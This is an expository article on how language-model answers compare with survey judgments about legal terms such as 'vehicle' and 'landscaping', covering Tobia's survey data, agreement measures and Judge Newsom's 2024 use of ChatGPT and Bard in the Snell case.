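# Comparing language-model and human judgments on open-textured legal terms

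## What is compared when people and models classify a case

Legal rules use general words such as "vehicle" or "landscaping", and courts have to decide whether an object or event falls under them. When the rule does not settle the question, US judges commonly ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand the word. Researchers have asked ordinary people this question in surveys. Since 2024, some judges and scholars have also asked large language models, which are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Other researchers have checked the models' answers against the surveys. People and models answer the same yes-or-no question, but the percentages reported in these comparisons measure different things, and a close match between people and models may support a strong claim or only a weak one.

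### Hart's rule against vehicles in the park

The standard example is an invented rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The British legal philosopher Hart (1958) used it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that people can regulate conduct with general words only if each word has some standard instance about which nobody feels any doubt. "Vehicle" must therefore have a "core of settled meaning". The core is surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Roller skates have wheels and move a person about, but they have no seat or engine. Nobody can deduce from the rule whether it covers them, so whoever applies it has to decide and take responsibility for the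 decision.

Philosophers say that a general word has open texture when nothing settles in advance whether it applies to some unforeseen or borderline cases. *Closing In on Open Texture* (Thornton, 2023) recounts that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945 as a kind of "possibility of vagueness", and that Hart adopted the phrase for law in 1961. Thornton argues that the two men were describing different phenomena, and legal scholars remain divided on the point. Here the term covers both cases that are already doubtful and cases that nobody has thought of. When *Statutory Interpretation* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, discussed Hart's rule against vehicles in a park sixty years after he posed it, its list of doubtful objects included drones. Surveys can ask only about cases that someone has already imagined, such as bicycles, so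 experiments of this kind bear mainly on borderline cases.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected to Hart's clear cases as well. As *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) recounts, he asked what would happen if a group of patriots wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes the memorial. Fuller concluded, in Schauer's summary, that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Even if that goes too far, whether the truck is a vehicle and whether the rule forbids it are separate questions, and a competent speaker may answer yes to one and no to the other. A survey result and a model's answer are therefore comparable only if the respondents and the model answered the same question.

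### Why courts ask for ordinary meaning

In US legal interpretation, the ordinary meaning of a legal text is what it would convey to an ordinary speaker of the language. Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) lists the usual reasons for consulting it: precedents and binding legal texts direct courts to do so, people plan their conduct around what they take a text to mean, and judges who must follow the common understanding have less room to read private beliefs into the law. Courts consult ordinary meaning when they interpret statutes, contracts, wills, patents and treaties. California's civil code, for instance, requires courts to read the words of a contract in their "ordinary and popular sense".

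Ordinary meaning matters most to textualists, who give priority to how a reader would understand the enacted words. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2023 update, the main rival theory is purposivism, which gives more weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve. But judges who aren't textualists also consult ordinary meaning. Tobia points to Justice Stephen Breyer, who in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998) searched dictionaries and newspaper databases for the ordinary sense of a statute's words, much as the textualist Justice Neil Gorsuch did in his first Supreme Court opinion.

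Engel and McAdams, who call themselves non-textualists, defend the practice with a thought experiment in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024). A judge must decide whether "vehicle" in a town's park ordinance includes a bicycle, and has found an excellent survey of the town's residents. Some pages are missing, so the judge knows only that either 99% or 1% of residents think the word includes a bicycle. Engel and McAdams think no theory of interpretation would tell the judge not to bother looking for the missing pages, and it is hard to disagree. But the example works because it is extreme. It shows that a near-unanimous answer is relevant and leaves open how much weight a judge should give a 55% majority.

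Engel and McAdams also address two objections. The legal scholar Brian Slocum warns that general evidence about a word may miss the context in which a statute uses it. Tara Leigh Grove, another legal scholar, points out that interpretation involves normative steps, such as deciding how well informed the imagined reader should be. Engel and McAdams grant much of this but reply that, once a judge has made those choices, a factual question remains about how readers understand the words. Their reply seems right, but evidence on that question can only inform the decision that Hart left to the judge.

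During oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English (quoted in *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025). Such a poll would produce a yes-rate, the percentage of answers that place an object or case under a term.

### What each percentage counts

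In a survey, a yes-rate of 55% means that 55 of every 100 people who answered said yes, but it does not measure how sure they were. The same rate could arise if 55 people were certain that the word applied and 45 were certain that it did not, or if all 100 wavered and slightly more of them chose yes. A middling yes-rate is therefore evidence of a borderline case, but not proof. The answer options also matter. The survey that Purushothama and colleagues used as their human benchmark let people answer "can't decide", so a yes-rate of 55% in that survey need not mean that 45% said no.

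A model that answers a question once gives only a verdict. Engel and McAdams explain that this is too little because, if one reading has a probability of 51% and the other 49%, a single best reply gives the more probable reading without indicating how close the two were. Researchers have three main ways of getting a graded answer instead.

One is to ask the same question many times in separate runs and count the replies. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece, known as a token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws vary. At temperature 1 they follow the model's own probabilities, so that, in an example from Engel and McAdams, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 should answer yes in about 70 of 100 runs. Lower temperatures exaggerate the lead of the more probable answer. If only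 two answers are possible and "yes" has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to about 0.84, and near zero almost every run returns yes. A yes-rate measured at a low temperature therefore makes the model look more decided than its temperature-1 probabilities imply. Even at temperature 1, the yes-rate describes runs of one model under one prompt. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.7, chance alone typically moves the rate by four or five percentage points. More runs reduce that error but do not add speakers to the sample.

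Researchers can also read the token probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether an insurance policy covered a loss and ended the prompt with "Final answer is:", so that the next token would usually be the verdict. For the plain yes-or-no question, they added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", and did the same for "no". Some probability always goes to other tokens. Suppose the forms of "yes" get 0.42, the forms of "no" get 0.28, and everything else gets 0.30. The difference between yes and no is then 0.14, while yes has 60% of the probability assigned to the two answers. Researchers have to choose which figure to compare with the human answers, and Purushothama and colleagues chose the difference.

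The probability read directly from a model and the frequency of an answer across repeated samples both describe how probable a piece of text is. Purushothama and colleagues explicitly decline to treat this probability as the model's confidence that the answer is correct. When the verdict is the first token, sampling at temperature 1 estimates the same probability that can be read directly. The two methods differ when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final "yes" then depends on the reasoning produced in that run. Engel and McAdams sampled repeatedly because probabilities were not readily available for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model they tested.

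Both methods so far rest on a direct prompt, which asks the model whether the term applies. A belief prompt asks the model to estimate how human respondents answered. Engel and McAdams took the idea from experiments with human participants, where researchers often ask people what they expect others to say. The reply can be a percentage or a point on a graded scale. A reply of "60%" is itself an estimate about people, so a single run can supply it. A model might say yes in every run of a direct prompt and still estimate that 55% of people would agree, just as a woman who is certain that a bicycle is not a vehicle may know that half her neighbours disagree. An accurate reply to a belief prompt is therefore evidence that the model predicts people's answers, but it does not show whether the model classifies objects as people do.

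Engel and McAdams treat a model's sampled answers like a sample of human participants and use their spread as a proxy for how the population reads the term. This is a large assumption, because people's answers differ with their experience, attention and understanding of the word, while a model's answers differ because the software draws at random from one fixed set of probabilities. The two spreads may coincide, since the model learned those probabilities from text that many people wrote, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. Purushothama and colleagues call their own version of the assumption a "linking hypothesis" and test it against survey data.

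### When the verdicts match and the distributions do not

Suppose a survey asks whether a pedal cart and a delivery van are vehicles. In this invented example, 55% of people say yes to the cart and 95% say yes to the van, while a model says yes to both in every run. People and the model have the same modal (most common) answer for each item, but their response distributions (how the answers to each item spread over the options) differ.

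| Item | People, yes-rate | Model, yes-rate | Modal answers | Gap | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal cart | 55% | 100% | both yes | 45 points | 0.52 |
| Delivery van | 95% | 100% | both yes | 5 points | 0.16 |

People are almost evenly divided on the cart, but a lawyer who saw only the model's answers would conclude that it is as clear a case as the van.

Several measures quantify such differences. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between human and model yes-rates, regardless of which is higher. It is the average of |h − m| over all items, where h is the human rate and m is the model's. In the example it is 25 points. This average depends heavily on the mix of items. With nine vans and one cart it would fall to nine points, but the model would still be badly wrong about the cart, the only object likely to be disputed in court.

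Rank correlation measures whether people and the model put the items in the same order, from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. In Spearman's version, when no items tie, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's rank among people and its rank for the model. Rank correlation is undefined in the example because the model does not rank one item above the other. A second invented model, with yes-rates of 10% for the cart and 20% for the van, would have a rank correlation of 1 even though it would give the wrong verdict on both.

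R-squared is the share of the variation in human yes-rates that a straight line through the model's scores accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of two sums, the squared distances of the human rates from the line divided by their squared distances from their own average. R-squared can be high even when the model's scores are far from the human rates, because the researcher fits the line to the data. It can also be high when the line slopes downwards, meaning that people say yes less often as the model's score rises. Purushothama and colleagues therefore report the slope as well. Their difference score, Δ, is the probability of "covered" minus the probability of "not covered", and if the model matched people perfectly, every item would fall on the line 0.5Δ + 0.5.

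The Jensen-Shannon distance compares two whole distributions and runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. For distributions P and Q with average M, it equals √(½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum of p·log₂(p/m) over the answer options. Purushothama and colleagues use it to compare a model's answer distributions before and after they reword a question.

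The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, D = max|F(x) − G(x)|, and calculates the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same source. On a yes/no item, D is the difference between the yes-rates. A finding of "no significant difference" may only reflect a small sample.

### Three meanings of a shared concept

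When a model scores well on one of these measures, people may say that it shares the human concept of a vehicle. That claim can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

Agreement between a model and people can mean that the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer on each item. This is a weak requirement. The hypothetical model that said yes to the cart and the van meets it, and so would a program that always printed "yes", if the researcher had chosen only items to which most people say yes.

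A stronger claim is that the model grades cases as people do, with yes-rates that are high where nearly everyone applies the word and close to 50% where people divide. If the rates are equal on every yes/no item, the verdicts are equal too. If only the order of the rates is the same, the verdicts may all differ, as they did for the model with rates of 10% and 20%. This standard is odd when applied to a single speaker, because no individual has a yes-rate of 55% for pedal carts in the way a population does. Each person in the survey gives one answer, and the 45 in 100 who say no speak English as well as the rest. A model that reproduced the human distribution would resemble the surveyed group as a whole more than any person in it.

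The most demanding claim is that the model applies the word by the same rule as people do, draws the same inferences from it and responds to context in the same way. Philosophers distinguish a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the rule or features by which it applies to them. Tobia describes two criteria that people may use for "vehicle": an extensive one that includes aeroplanes, canoes and even drones, and a prototypical one that includes only cars and similar things. Two speakers with different criteria will still agree about every car. A speaker who learns that some unfamiliar object is a vehicle will also infer that it moves and probably that it carries something. Context can affect both how people apply a rule and what they take its words to cover. Many people who call a truck a vehicle would presumably still let Fuller's memorial into the park.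 Engel and McAdams note that a town's residents might leave bicycles out of "vehicle" in an ordinance on liability insurance, which would create only a weak presumption about the same word in the park rule. Equal yes-rates on a fixed list of objects do not establish any of this, because different rules can produce the same rates.

How much a model must have in common with people depends on what a court wants from the model. If a good survey has already covered an object, a matching grade is enough, but the court could simply cite the survey. A model is attractive mainly for words and cases that nobody has surveyed. Its match with people on older items supports its new answer only if whatever produced that match also works for the new case. The best reason to expect this would be that the model and people use the same rule.

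## Tobia's 2020 survey on the word "vehicle"

Tobia tested whether dictionaries and searches of large text collections, two tools judges use to find ordinary meaning, lead to the same answers people give when asked directly. He therefore surveyed people, and researchers now use the results as a benchmark for language models. For the word "vehicle", the results show the share of respondents who said that each of 25 objects was a vehicle. Engel and McAdams, who later put the same question to GPT-3.5, regard his study as the best available evidence on the word. Any claim that a model matches or misses human judgment on these objects is subject to the limits of that evidence.

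### Judging vehicles and judging "ailacs"

Tobia's immediate target was legal corpus linguistics, whose advocates want judges to search a collection of texts, called a corpus, to see how often people use a disputed word in one sense or another. The judge Thomas Lee and the legal scholar Stephen Mouritsen illustrated the method in 2018 with Hart's park rule. They listed the fifty words that most typically appear near "vehicle" in a corpus of online news, then read a random sample of 100 passages using it. In the sample, 91% referred to automobiles and none to a bicycle or an aeroplane, as Sytsma recounts in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence* (2023). A further search found a few bicycles but still no aeroplane. A post about this work on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy raises the question of whether a use of a word can be ordinary if it is possible but unattested.

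For his first experiment, Tobia recruited 206 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. The concept group answered ten yes-or-no questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" The dictionary group read a definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", with a second sense about agents of transmission. The corpus group read Lee and Mouritsen's list of neighbouring words and nine of their passages. To hide from these last two groups that their material described the word "vehicle", Tobia used an invented noun, "ailac", in the definition and the passages, and asked whether a car is an ailac. If he had used the real word, participants could have answered correctly from their own knowledge of English rather than from the definition.

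The people with corpus data were much stricter than the others. Only about half of them counted a bus as a vehicle, and most rejected bicycles, aeroplanes and golf carts, which most of the concept group accepted. The dictionary users' answers were close to the concept group's, but most of the ten objects were vehicles, so a broad definition could wrongly include only a few.

In a second experiment that helps explain the pattern, 82 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each object is "a prototypical vehicle" and that it is "technically a vehicle". The corpus users' yes-rates correlated at 0.93 with the prototypical ratings, and the dictionary users' at 0.95 with the technical ratings. The concept group's yes-rates correlated at 0.99 with the technical ratings and only 0.72 with the prototypical ones. Correlations across ten objects are imprecise, but the concept group's results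 suggest that people asked only "Is it a vehicle?" mostly consider whether the object technically counts as one, while a court may be looking for a narrower meaning.

The third experiment extended the list to 25 objects. To give the dictionary a harder test, Tobia added things that are vehicles only on a very broad reading, such as crutches and a zip line. He gave this version to 201 people on Mechanical Turk, 232 law students at Harvard, Yale and Columbia, and 96 US judges. In a fourth experiment, 2,835 online participants judged one of ten terms: vehicle, carry, interpreter, labor, tangible object, weapon, animal, clothing, food or furniture. Each term had its own 25 items. Tobia also changed the corpus and the invented word, took his definitions from Merriam-Webster, and ran the dictionary condition once with the dictionary's examples and once without.

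### The 25 yes-rates

Tobia published the results for "vehicle" as a chart. Engel and McAdams obtained the data from him and printed the exact percentages, which the table rounds. The counts and standard errors assume that 73 people judged each object.

| Object | Yes answers out of 73 | Yes-rate | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 71 | 97% | 1.9 |
| Car; bus | 69 each | 95% | 2.7 |
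| Vehicle; automobile; ambulance | 68 each | 93% | 3.0 |
| Golf cart | 64 | 88% | 3.8 |
| Moped | 60 | 82% | 4.5 |
| Helicopter | 57 | 78% | 4.8 |
| Horse-drawn carriage | 55 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Aeroplane | 54 | 74% | 5.1 |
| Bicycle | 49 | 67% | 5.5 |
| World War II memorial truck | 48 | 66% | 5.6 |
| Electric wheelchair | 37 | 51% | 5.9 |
| Wooden canoe | 33 | 45% | 5.8 |
| Skateboard | 23 | 32% | 5.4 |
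| Toy car; life raft | 22 each | 30% | 5.4 |
| Baby stroller | 19 | 26% | 5.1 |
| Drone | 14 | 19% | 4.6 |
| Roller skates; pogo stick | 11 each | 15% | 4.2 |
| Zip line | 7 | 10% | 3.4 |
| Baby shoulder-carrier | 6 | 8% | 3.2 |
| Crutches | 4 | 5% | 2.7 |

The responses clearly fit Hart's distinction between core and penumbra. Almost all respondents agreed about trucks and crutches, but they split almost evenly on wheelchairs and canoes. Tobia concludes that there may be no clear fact about whether "vehicle" includes a canoe. A third of respondents said that the memorial truck was not a vehicle, perhaps because Tobia described it as nonfunctioning. This result is surprising because Fuller's example depends on everyone accepting that the truck is a vehicle.

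### How many people stand behind each percentage

Engel and McAdams write that 2,835 people answered these questions, but that is the total for the fourth experiment, in which Tobia divided participants among ten terms and four conditions. That averages about 71 people for each of the forty combinations, so only about 71 can have judged canoes under the plain word "vehicle".

Whichever experiment the rates came from, each is almost certainly based on 73 people, because all 25 are multiples of 1/73. The truck's 97.26%, for example, is 71/73, and the wheelchair's 50.68% is 37/73. A sample of 2,835 would almost never produce that pattern. The 73 people probably took part in the third experiment, since Tobia's chart shows their answers beside those of the judges and law students, whom he tested only in that experiment. His error figures for its online participants fit groups of 61 people with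 corpus data and 66 with the dictionary. Adding the 73 gives a total of 200, one short of the 201 he reports.

The standard error of a yes-rate p from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, it is 5.9 percentage points with 73 people and would be 0.9 points with 2,835. The 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 62% for the wheelchair and from 34% to 57% for the canoe, so the true yes-rate for either object could be above or below 50%. The order of objects with similar yes-rates is also uncertain, since the bicycle and the memorial truck differ by only one person's answer. Large differences, such as the one between a golf cart and a skateboard, are reliable.

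Sampling error also limits how well a model can score against these data. A model that exactly matched the yes-rates of the population Tobia sampled would still typically differ from his figures by an average of about 3.4 points across the 25 objects. A mean absolute error of 4 points would therefore be close to perfect, and errors of 5 and 6 points for two models would be little evidence that one is better than the other.

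Careless answers are another source of noise. One of the 25 questions was whether a vehicle is a vehicle, and five of the 73 people said no. Tobia suspects that a few participants answered at random or without paying attention, but he points out that most cannot have done so, because random answers would have pulled every rate towards 50%. Someone who picks at random gets this question right half the time, so five wrong answers suggest about ten careless people, or 14% of the sample. Only two people said a truck is not a vehicle, which suggests about four. If 10% answered at random, the bicycle's rate among the attentive would be 69% instead of 67%, a negligible difference. The effect matters more for rates near 0% or 100%, and carelessness alone could account for all four people who called crutches a vehicle. A model that always says yes to the truck and no to the crutches may therefore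 be closer to attentive English speakers than the survey results are.

### Judges and law students

In Tobia's third experiment, judges, law students and online participants classified the objects in much the same way. Judges and law students split about as evenly as online participants on whether a canoe is a vehicle, so legal training did not settle the borderline cases. Pooling all three conditions, Tobia found no sign that the groups differed in how they used dictionaries or corpus data. Judges were somewhat more likely to say yes overall. Their odds of doing so were 1.54 times those of the online participants (95% interval 1.06 to 2.25), while the law students' odds were almost the same as the online participants'.

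The similarity eases the worry that people on Mechanical Turk are unusual speakers of English, but it rests on few judges. Tobia emailed about 700 judges, and 96 completed the experiment, or about 32 in each condition. With samples that small, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the survey could easily have missed a ten-point gap between judges and laypeople on a single object.

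### How far dictionaries and corpus data strayed

To calculate error rates, Tobia counted an object as part of a word's ordinary meaning if enough of the concept group said yes, trying cutoffs of 50%, 75% and 90%. All the judges in that group called a bus a vehicle, so it passes every cutoff. Only 68% of the judges with corpus data called it one, so the error for a bus is 32%. He averaged these errors over the objects. He also calculated the average gap between the two groups' yes-rates, which needs no cutoff and is the same as mean absolute error.

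| Participants and terms | Corpus, error at 50% cutoff | Corpus, average gap | Dictionary, error at 50% cutoff | Dictionary, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, "vehicle" | 30.3% | 22.4 points | 29.9% | 22.4 points |
| Law students, "vehicle" | 27.8% | 25.0 points | 28.6% | 16.7 points |
| Online participants, "vehicle" | 32.5% | 24.1 points | 33.8% | 21.7 points |
| Online participants, ten terms | 41.9% | 25.1 points | 34.2% | 18.4 points |

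The dictionary figures in the last row come from the definitions with examples. Tobia summarizes his error rates as 20 to 35%, which understates some of them. Corpus users erred about 40% of the time across the ten terms, and judges with a dictionary erred about half the time at the 90% cutoff.

Judges with corpus data excluded things that most people consider vehicles, while judges with a dictionary included things that most people don't, such as roller skates and baby carriers. At the 50% cutoff, 81% of the judges with corpus data wrongly excluded aeroplanes. Nearly every judge with a dictionary classified canoes, bicycles and aeroplanes as vehicles, but almost none with corpus data did.

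Some of these errors depend more on the cutoff than on the tool. In the concept group, 45% said yes to the canoe, which is just under half, so every dictionary user who accepts it counts as mistaken. If four more of the 73 people had said yes, all those answers would have counted as correct. The average gaps do not depend on a cutoff, which makes them useful for assessing language models. A model that misses the human rates by 20 points on average does about as well as a person who has only a dictionary definition of a nonsense word.

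### Whether a survey can be the standard

Tobia calculated error rates by treating the survey answers as correct and checking the other tools against them. Other researchers have taken the same approach. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes a new line of research that surveys ordinary people to find out whether textualist judges reached the right answer. Sytsma quotes Klapper and colleagues, who think it best to "simply ask ordinary people how they would read and apply a disputed term".

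Lee and Mouritsen replied to Tobia in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021). They argue that his study design makes the data unhelpful, that he ignored the grammatical and practical context in which people encounter a word, and that corpus data performed poorly because of how he built his corpus condition. In passages that Engel and McAdams quote, they call survey evidence a measure of "linguistic performance" and only "one indirect method" of studying how people use and understand words.

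Lee and Mouritsen's complaint about the corpus condition has some merit. A participant who reads nine passages about ailacs cannot search for more, whereas a linguist can, and Lee and Mouritsen found bicycles when they searched further. But Tobia took the word list and the passages from their published example, so his survey fairly tested what a judge would learn from that example alone. The complaint also does not apply to the concept group, whose answers are the benchmark, although their objection about context does.

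Sytsma doubts that corpora and surveys conflict. He repeated the search for neighbouring words in a corpus with more varied sources. "Airplane" and "bicycle" were again missing from the top fifty, but so was "automobile", even though an automobile is clearly a vehicle. A word's absence from the list shows at most that people do not often use it near "vehicle". The uses of "vehicle" that Sytsma found on further searching closely matched the judgments of the majority or near-majority of Tobia's participants. This is good evidence that the survey's broad sorting of objects is not a product of the questionnaire. It cannot confirm the percentages, because finding a use in a corpus does not show how many people would accept it.

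Fenner Tanswell and colleagues tested another way of questioning people in *Comparative Judgement for Experimental Philosophy* (2023). In comparative judgement, participants see two items at a time and choose the one that fits better, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. In the usual model, an item with score a is chosen over an item with score b with probability e^a/(e^a + e^b). Engel and McAdams cite the study as support for the basic order of objects in Tobia's results. Participants don't have to answer yes or no about whether a canoe is a vehicle, but the scale can't show where the category ends because comparisons alone don't set a point at which the answer changes from yes to no.

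### Scoring features instead of counting answers

Gries, Slocum and Tobia (2024), in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, propose an alternative to both surveys and lists of neighbouring words. They note that "electric" comes first on Lee and Mouritsen's list. People often say "electric vehicle" because the typical vehicle is not electric, and they hardly ever say "round wheel" because every wheel is round. Features speakers take for granted may therefore rarely appear in the words nearby.

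The proposal starts from a term's intension and draws on prototype theory, the psychological view that some members of a category are better examples of it than others, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. A feature counts for more if many members of the category have it and most other things do not, a property called cue validity. If a sample contains 100 birds and 100 other things, and all the birds and two of the other things have beaks, the probability that something with a beak is a bird is 100/102, or about 98%. For "vehicle", Gries and his co-authors chose six features: wheels, an engine, an internal combustion engine, a steering wheel, the capacity to carry people or goods, and a design for use on roads.

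They describe two ways to weight each feature. In the first, people label the features of objects in hundreds of passages. Their data for this method are only simulated and largely random, and a toilet ranks above a bus in them. The second uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. The similarity between a feature word and "vehicle" gives that feature's weight, w. An object's score is Σwx/6, where x is 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it does not.

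Embeddings can score an object even if its name does not occur in the corpus, which is their main attraction for courts that apply old statutes to new inventions. Gries and colleagues trained embeddings on American texts from the 1950s and scored the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter that did not yet exist. It received 0.31, below cars and trucks at 0.37 and above aeroplanes at 0.26 and forklifts at 0.23. Tables and gloves scored zero.

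Gries and colleagues say that lawyers cannot manipulate the method, because a useless feature will receive a low weight, but somebody still has to decide which features an object has. They coded the forklift as something that does not carry people or goods, although forklifts are built to move goods. If they had coded it as a carrier, it would have the same features as the Segway, and its score would rise to 0.31, above the aeroplane. The scores also have no cutoff, and the article checks them against intuition for seven objects, not against Tobia's 25 yes-rates. Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, recommends embeddings over large language models, partly because other researchers can replicate the results more easily, which is a real advantage but does not show that a score such as the forklift's is right.

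### When the question includes a rule

The question Tobia put to his concept group mentioned neither a park nor a rule. He acknowledges that wording can change which sense of "vehicle" is appropriate. A ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might cover only more typical ones. The 67% result for bicycles doesn't show whether either ban would cover them, because his respondents did not judge those wordings.

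Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida studied how people apply whole rules in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). They asked people whether an act violated a rule, varying whether the act broke the rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. Both factors affected the answers, and wording had more influence overall. Purpose gained influence when the experimental conditions favoured spontaneous judgment, while people kept closer to the wording when the conditions encouraged analysis. The results partly support both Hart's and Fuller's accounts of how people read rules, and they show that the share of people who find a violation depends partly on how much thought the researcher asks of them.

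A legal setting can also change what people take a word to mean. Tobia, Slocum and the legal scholar Victoria Nourse asked laypeople about the language of law and found that they were often willing to defer to legal experts and accept technical meanings. A reader who knows that "vehicle" appears in a statute may suppose that the law has its own definition, and may answer differently from someone who hears the word on its own. Answers to a context-free question may therefore not capture how ordinary people understand the word in a statute.

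Martinez, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, tested words from 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one canon of interpretation to another. A canon is a rule of thumb for reading legal language, such as the rule that a general term at the end of a list covers only things like those listed before it. Martinez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers to interpret the words. About three-quarters of the participants tended to agree on one reading in a given case, a much clearer majority than Tobia found for wheelchairs or canoes. The courts had chosen the majority's reading in four out of five cases. In the rest, judges who claimed to follow the plain meaning had chosen a reading that most participants did not share.

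## Judge Newsom's 2024 opinions on consulting language models

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, calls surveys like Tobia's interesting but "wildly impractical", because judges and lawyers lack the time and resources to poll the public about disputed words. In 2024 he wrote two opinions suggesting that courts might consult language models instead. Both are concurrences, in which a judge agrees with the outcome but adds his own reasons, so they do not bind later courts. The models' answers did not affect the result in either case.

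### *Snell* and the in-ground trampoline

James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, agreed to lower a family's above-ground trampoline to ground level. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), he dug a pit, installed a drain, built concrete-block retaining walls, topped them with a wooden cap and lowered the assembled trampoline into place. A few years later, a girl's father sued, alleging that she had fallen off the trampoline and hit her face on the wooden board around it. Snell asked his insurer to defend him. His policy covered only injuries arising from the operations it listed, and the only one listed was "Insured performs landscaping".

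The policy did not define "landscaping". The trial court held that the word's everyday meaning does not include installing a trampoline, and it ruled for the insurer. The appeal judges also ruled for the insurer, but without deciding what the word means. On his insurance application, Snell had answered "No" to a question about "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection", and under Alabama law the application is part of the policy. That answer ruled out coverage even if the court found "landscaping" ambiguous and read it in Snell's favour.

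Newsom joined this ruling in full, but he had spent hours on the word "landscaping" before he saw that the court could avoid it. In his concurrence (Eleventh Circuit, 2024), he explains that the dictionaries gave him no single test. If landscaping must be natural, walkways and accent lights do not count. If it must improve the look of the land, regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement does not count, although Newsom had once regraded his own yard and considered that landscaping. Photographs of Snell's project did not look like landscaping to him, but he could not say why and did not want to decide on instinct.

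At Newsom's suggestion, a law clerk asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT replied that the word refers to altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and gave planting, paths, fences and water features as examples. The answer matched Newsom's own impression, which made him wary of relying on it, so he then asked, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, because a trampoline would change the look and function of the space. Newsom then put both questions to Google's chatbot Bard. It gave a similar definition but said the trampoline question was a matter of opinion, since the answer was yes under a broad definition and no under one limited to vegetation.

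Newsom concludes that both models' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". He counts the pit, the retaining wall and the wooden cap as part of that work, but neither of his questions mentioned them, even though the girl had allegedly hit the wood. He also didn't ask whether her injury arose from landscaping, which was the connection the policy required. He reports only one reply from each model to each question, too few to estimate how often each would answer yes. On the trampoline question, Bard's hedged reply is arguably more useful than ChatGPT's yes, because it identified the two readings that made the case hard, which ChatGPT's reply omitted.

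### The case for asking a model

Newsom's main argument is that courts looking for ordinary meaning want to know how people talk, and language models learn from what people have written, including novels, dissertations, gossip and comment threads. Citing Engel and McAdams, he says GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 400 to 500 billion words. The word "landscaping" appears in such text on professional websites and in do-it-yourself advice, advertisements and government records. He reasons that a model trained on all this should be able to predict how ordinary people use the word. Newsom considers it "scarcely debatable" that the training text is at least relevant evidence, and on that limited point he is surely right.

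He adds that models take account of context. They can distinguish the bat that lives in an attic from the one a baseball player swings, and they can explain whole phrases, which dictionaries often leave out. Judges usually look up each word of a phrase and combine the definitions. Newsom points out in his later opinion that this method fails for "white noise", because the definitions of "white" and "noise" don't add up to the meaning of the phrase.

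Newsom's questions to language models about landscaping were free, while the online *Oxford English Dictionary* and the main legal databases charge for access. Members of the public can ask the same questions as a judge, and he hopes this will make interpretation more democratic.

Newsom argues that courts already tolerate as much obscurity in dictionaries as they would in language models, though he does not claim that anyone can see inside a model. Merriam-Webster's editors collect examples of usage in a database of more than 70 million words and rely on their own judgment to write the entries. Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, leading advocates of textualism, warned that publishers may have produced a dictionary hastily and cheaply. Judges then choose among the definitions and seldom explain how. Newsom printed his questions and the models' replies in an appendix,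 where readers can see that Bard hedged, and he recommends that other judges also publish their questions and the replies.

Newsom's comparison of language models with corpus linguistics is less convincing. He prefers models partly because critics say the people who compile a corpus have too much discretion over what goes into it. But the companies that build language models also select and filter the training text, and Newsom admits he is not certain what it contains.

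In the concurrence, Newsom also responds to several worries about the models, including that they sometimes "hallucinate", or produce false statements. A lawyer had already filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Newsom thinks hallucination matters less when a judge asks for a word's general meaning than when the question has one specific answer. The opposite may be true in practice, because a judge can check in minutes whether a case exists but has no quick way to check a plausible account of how people use a word.

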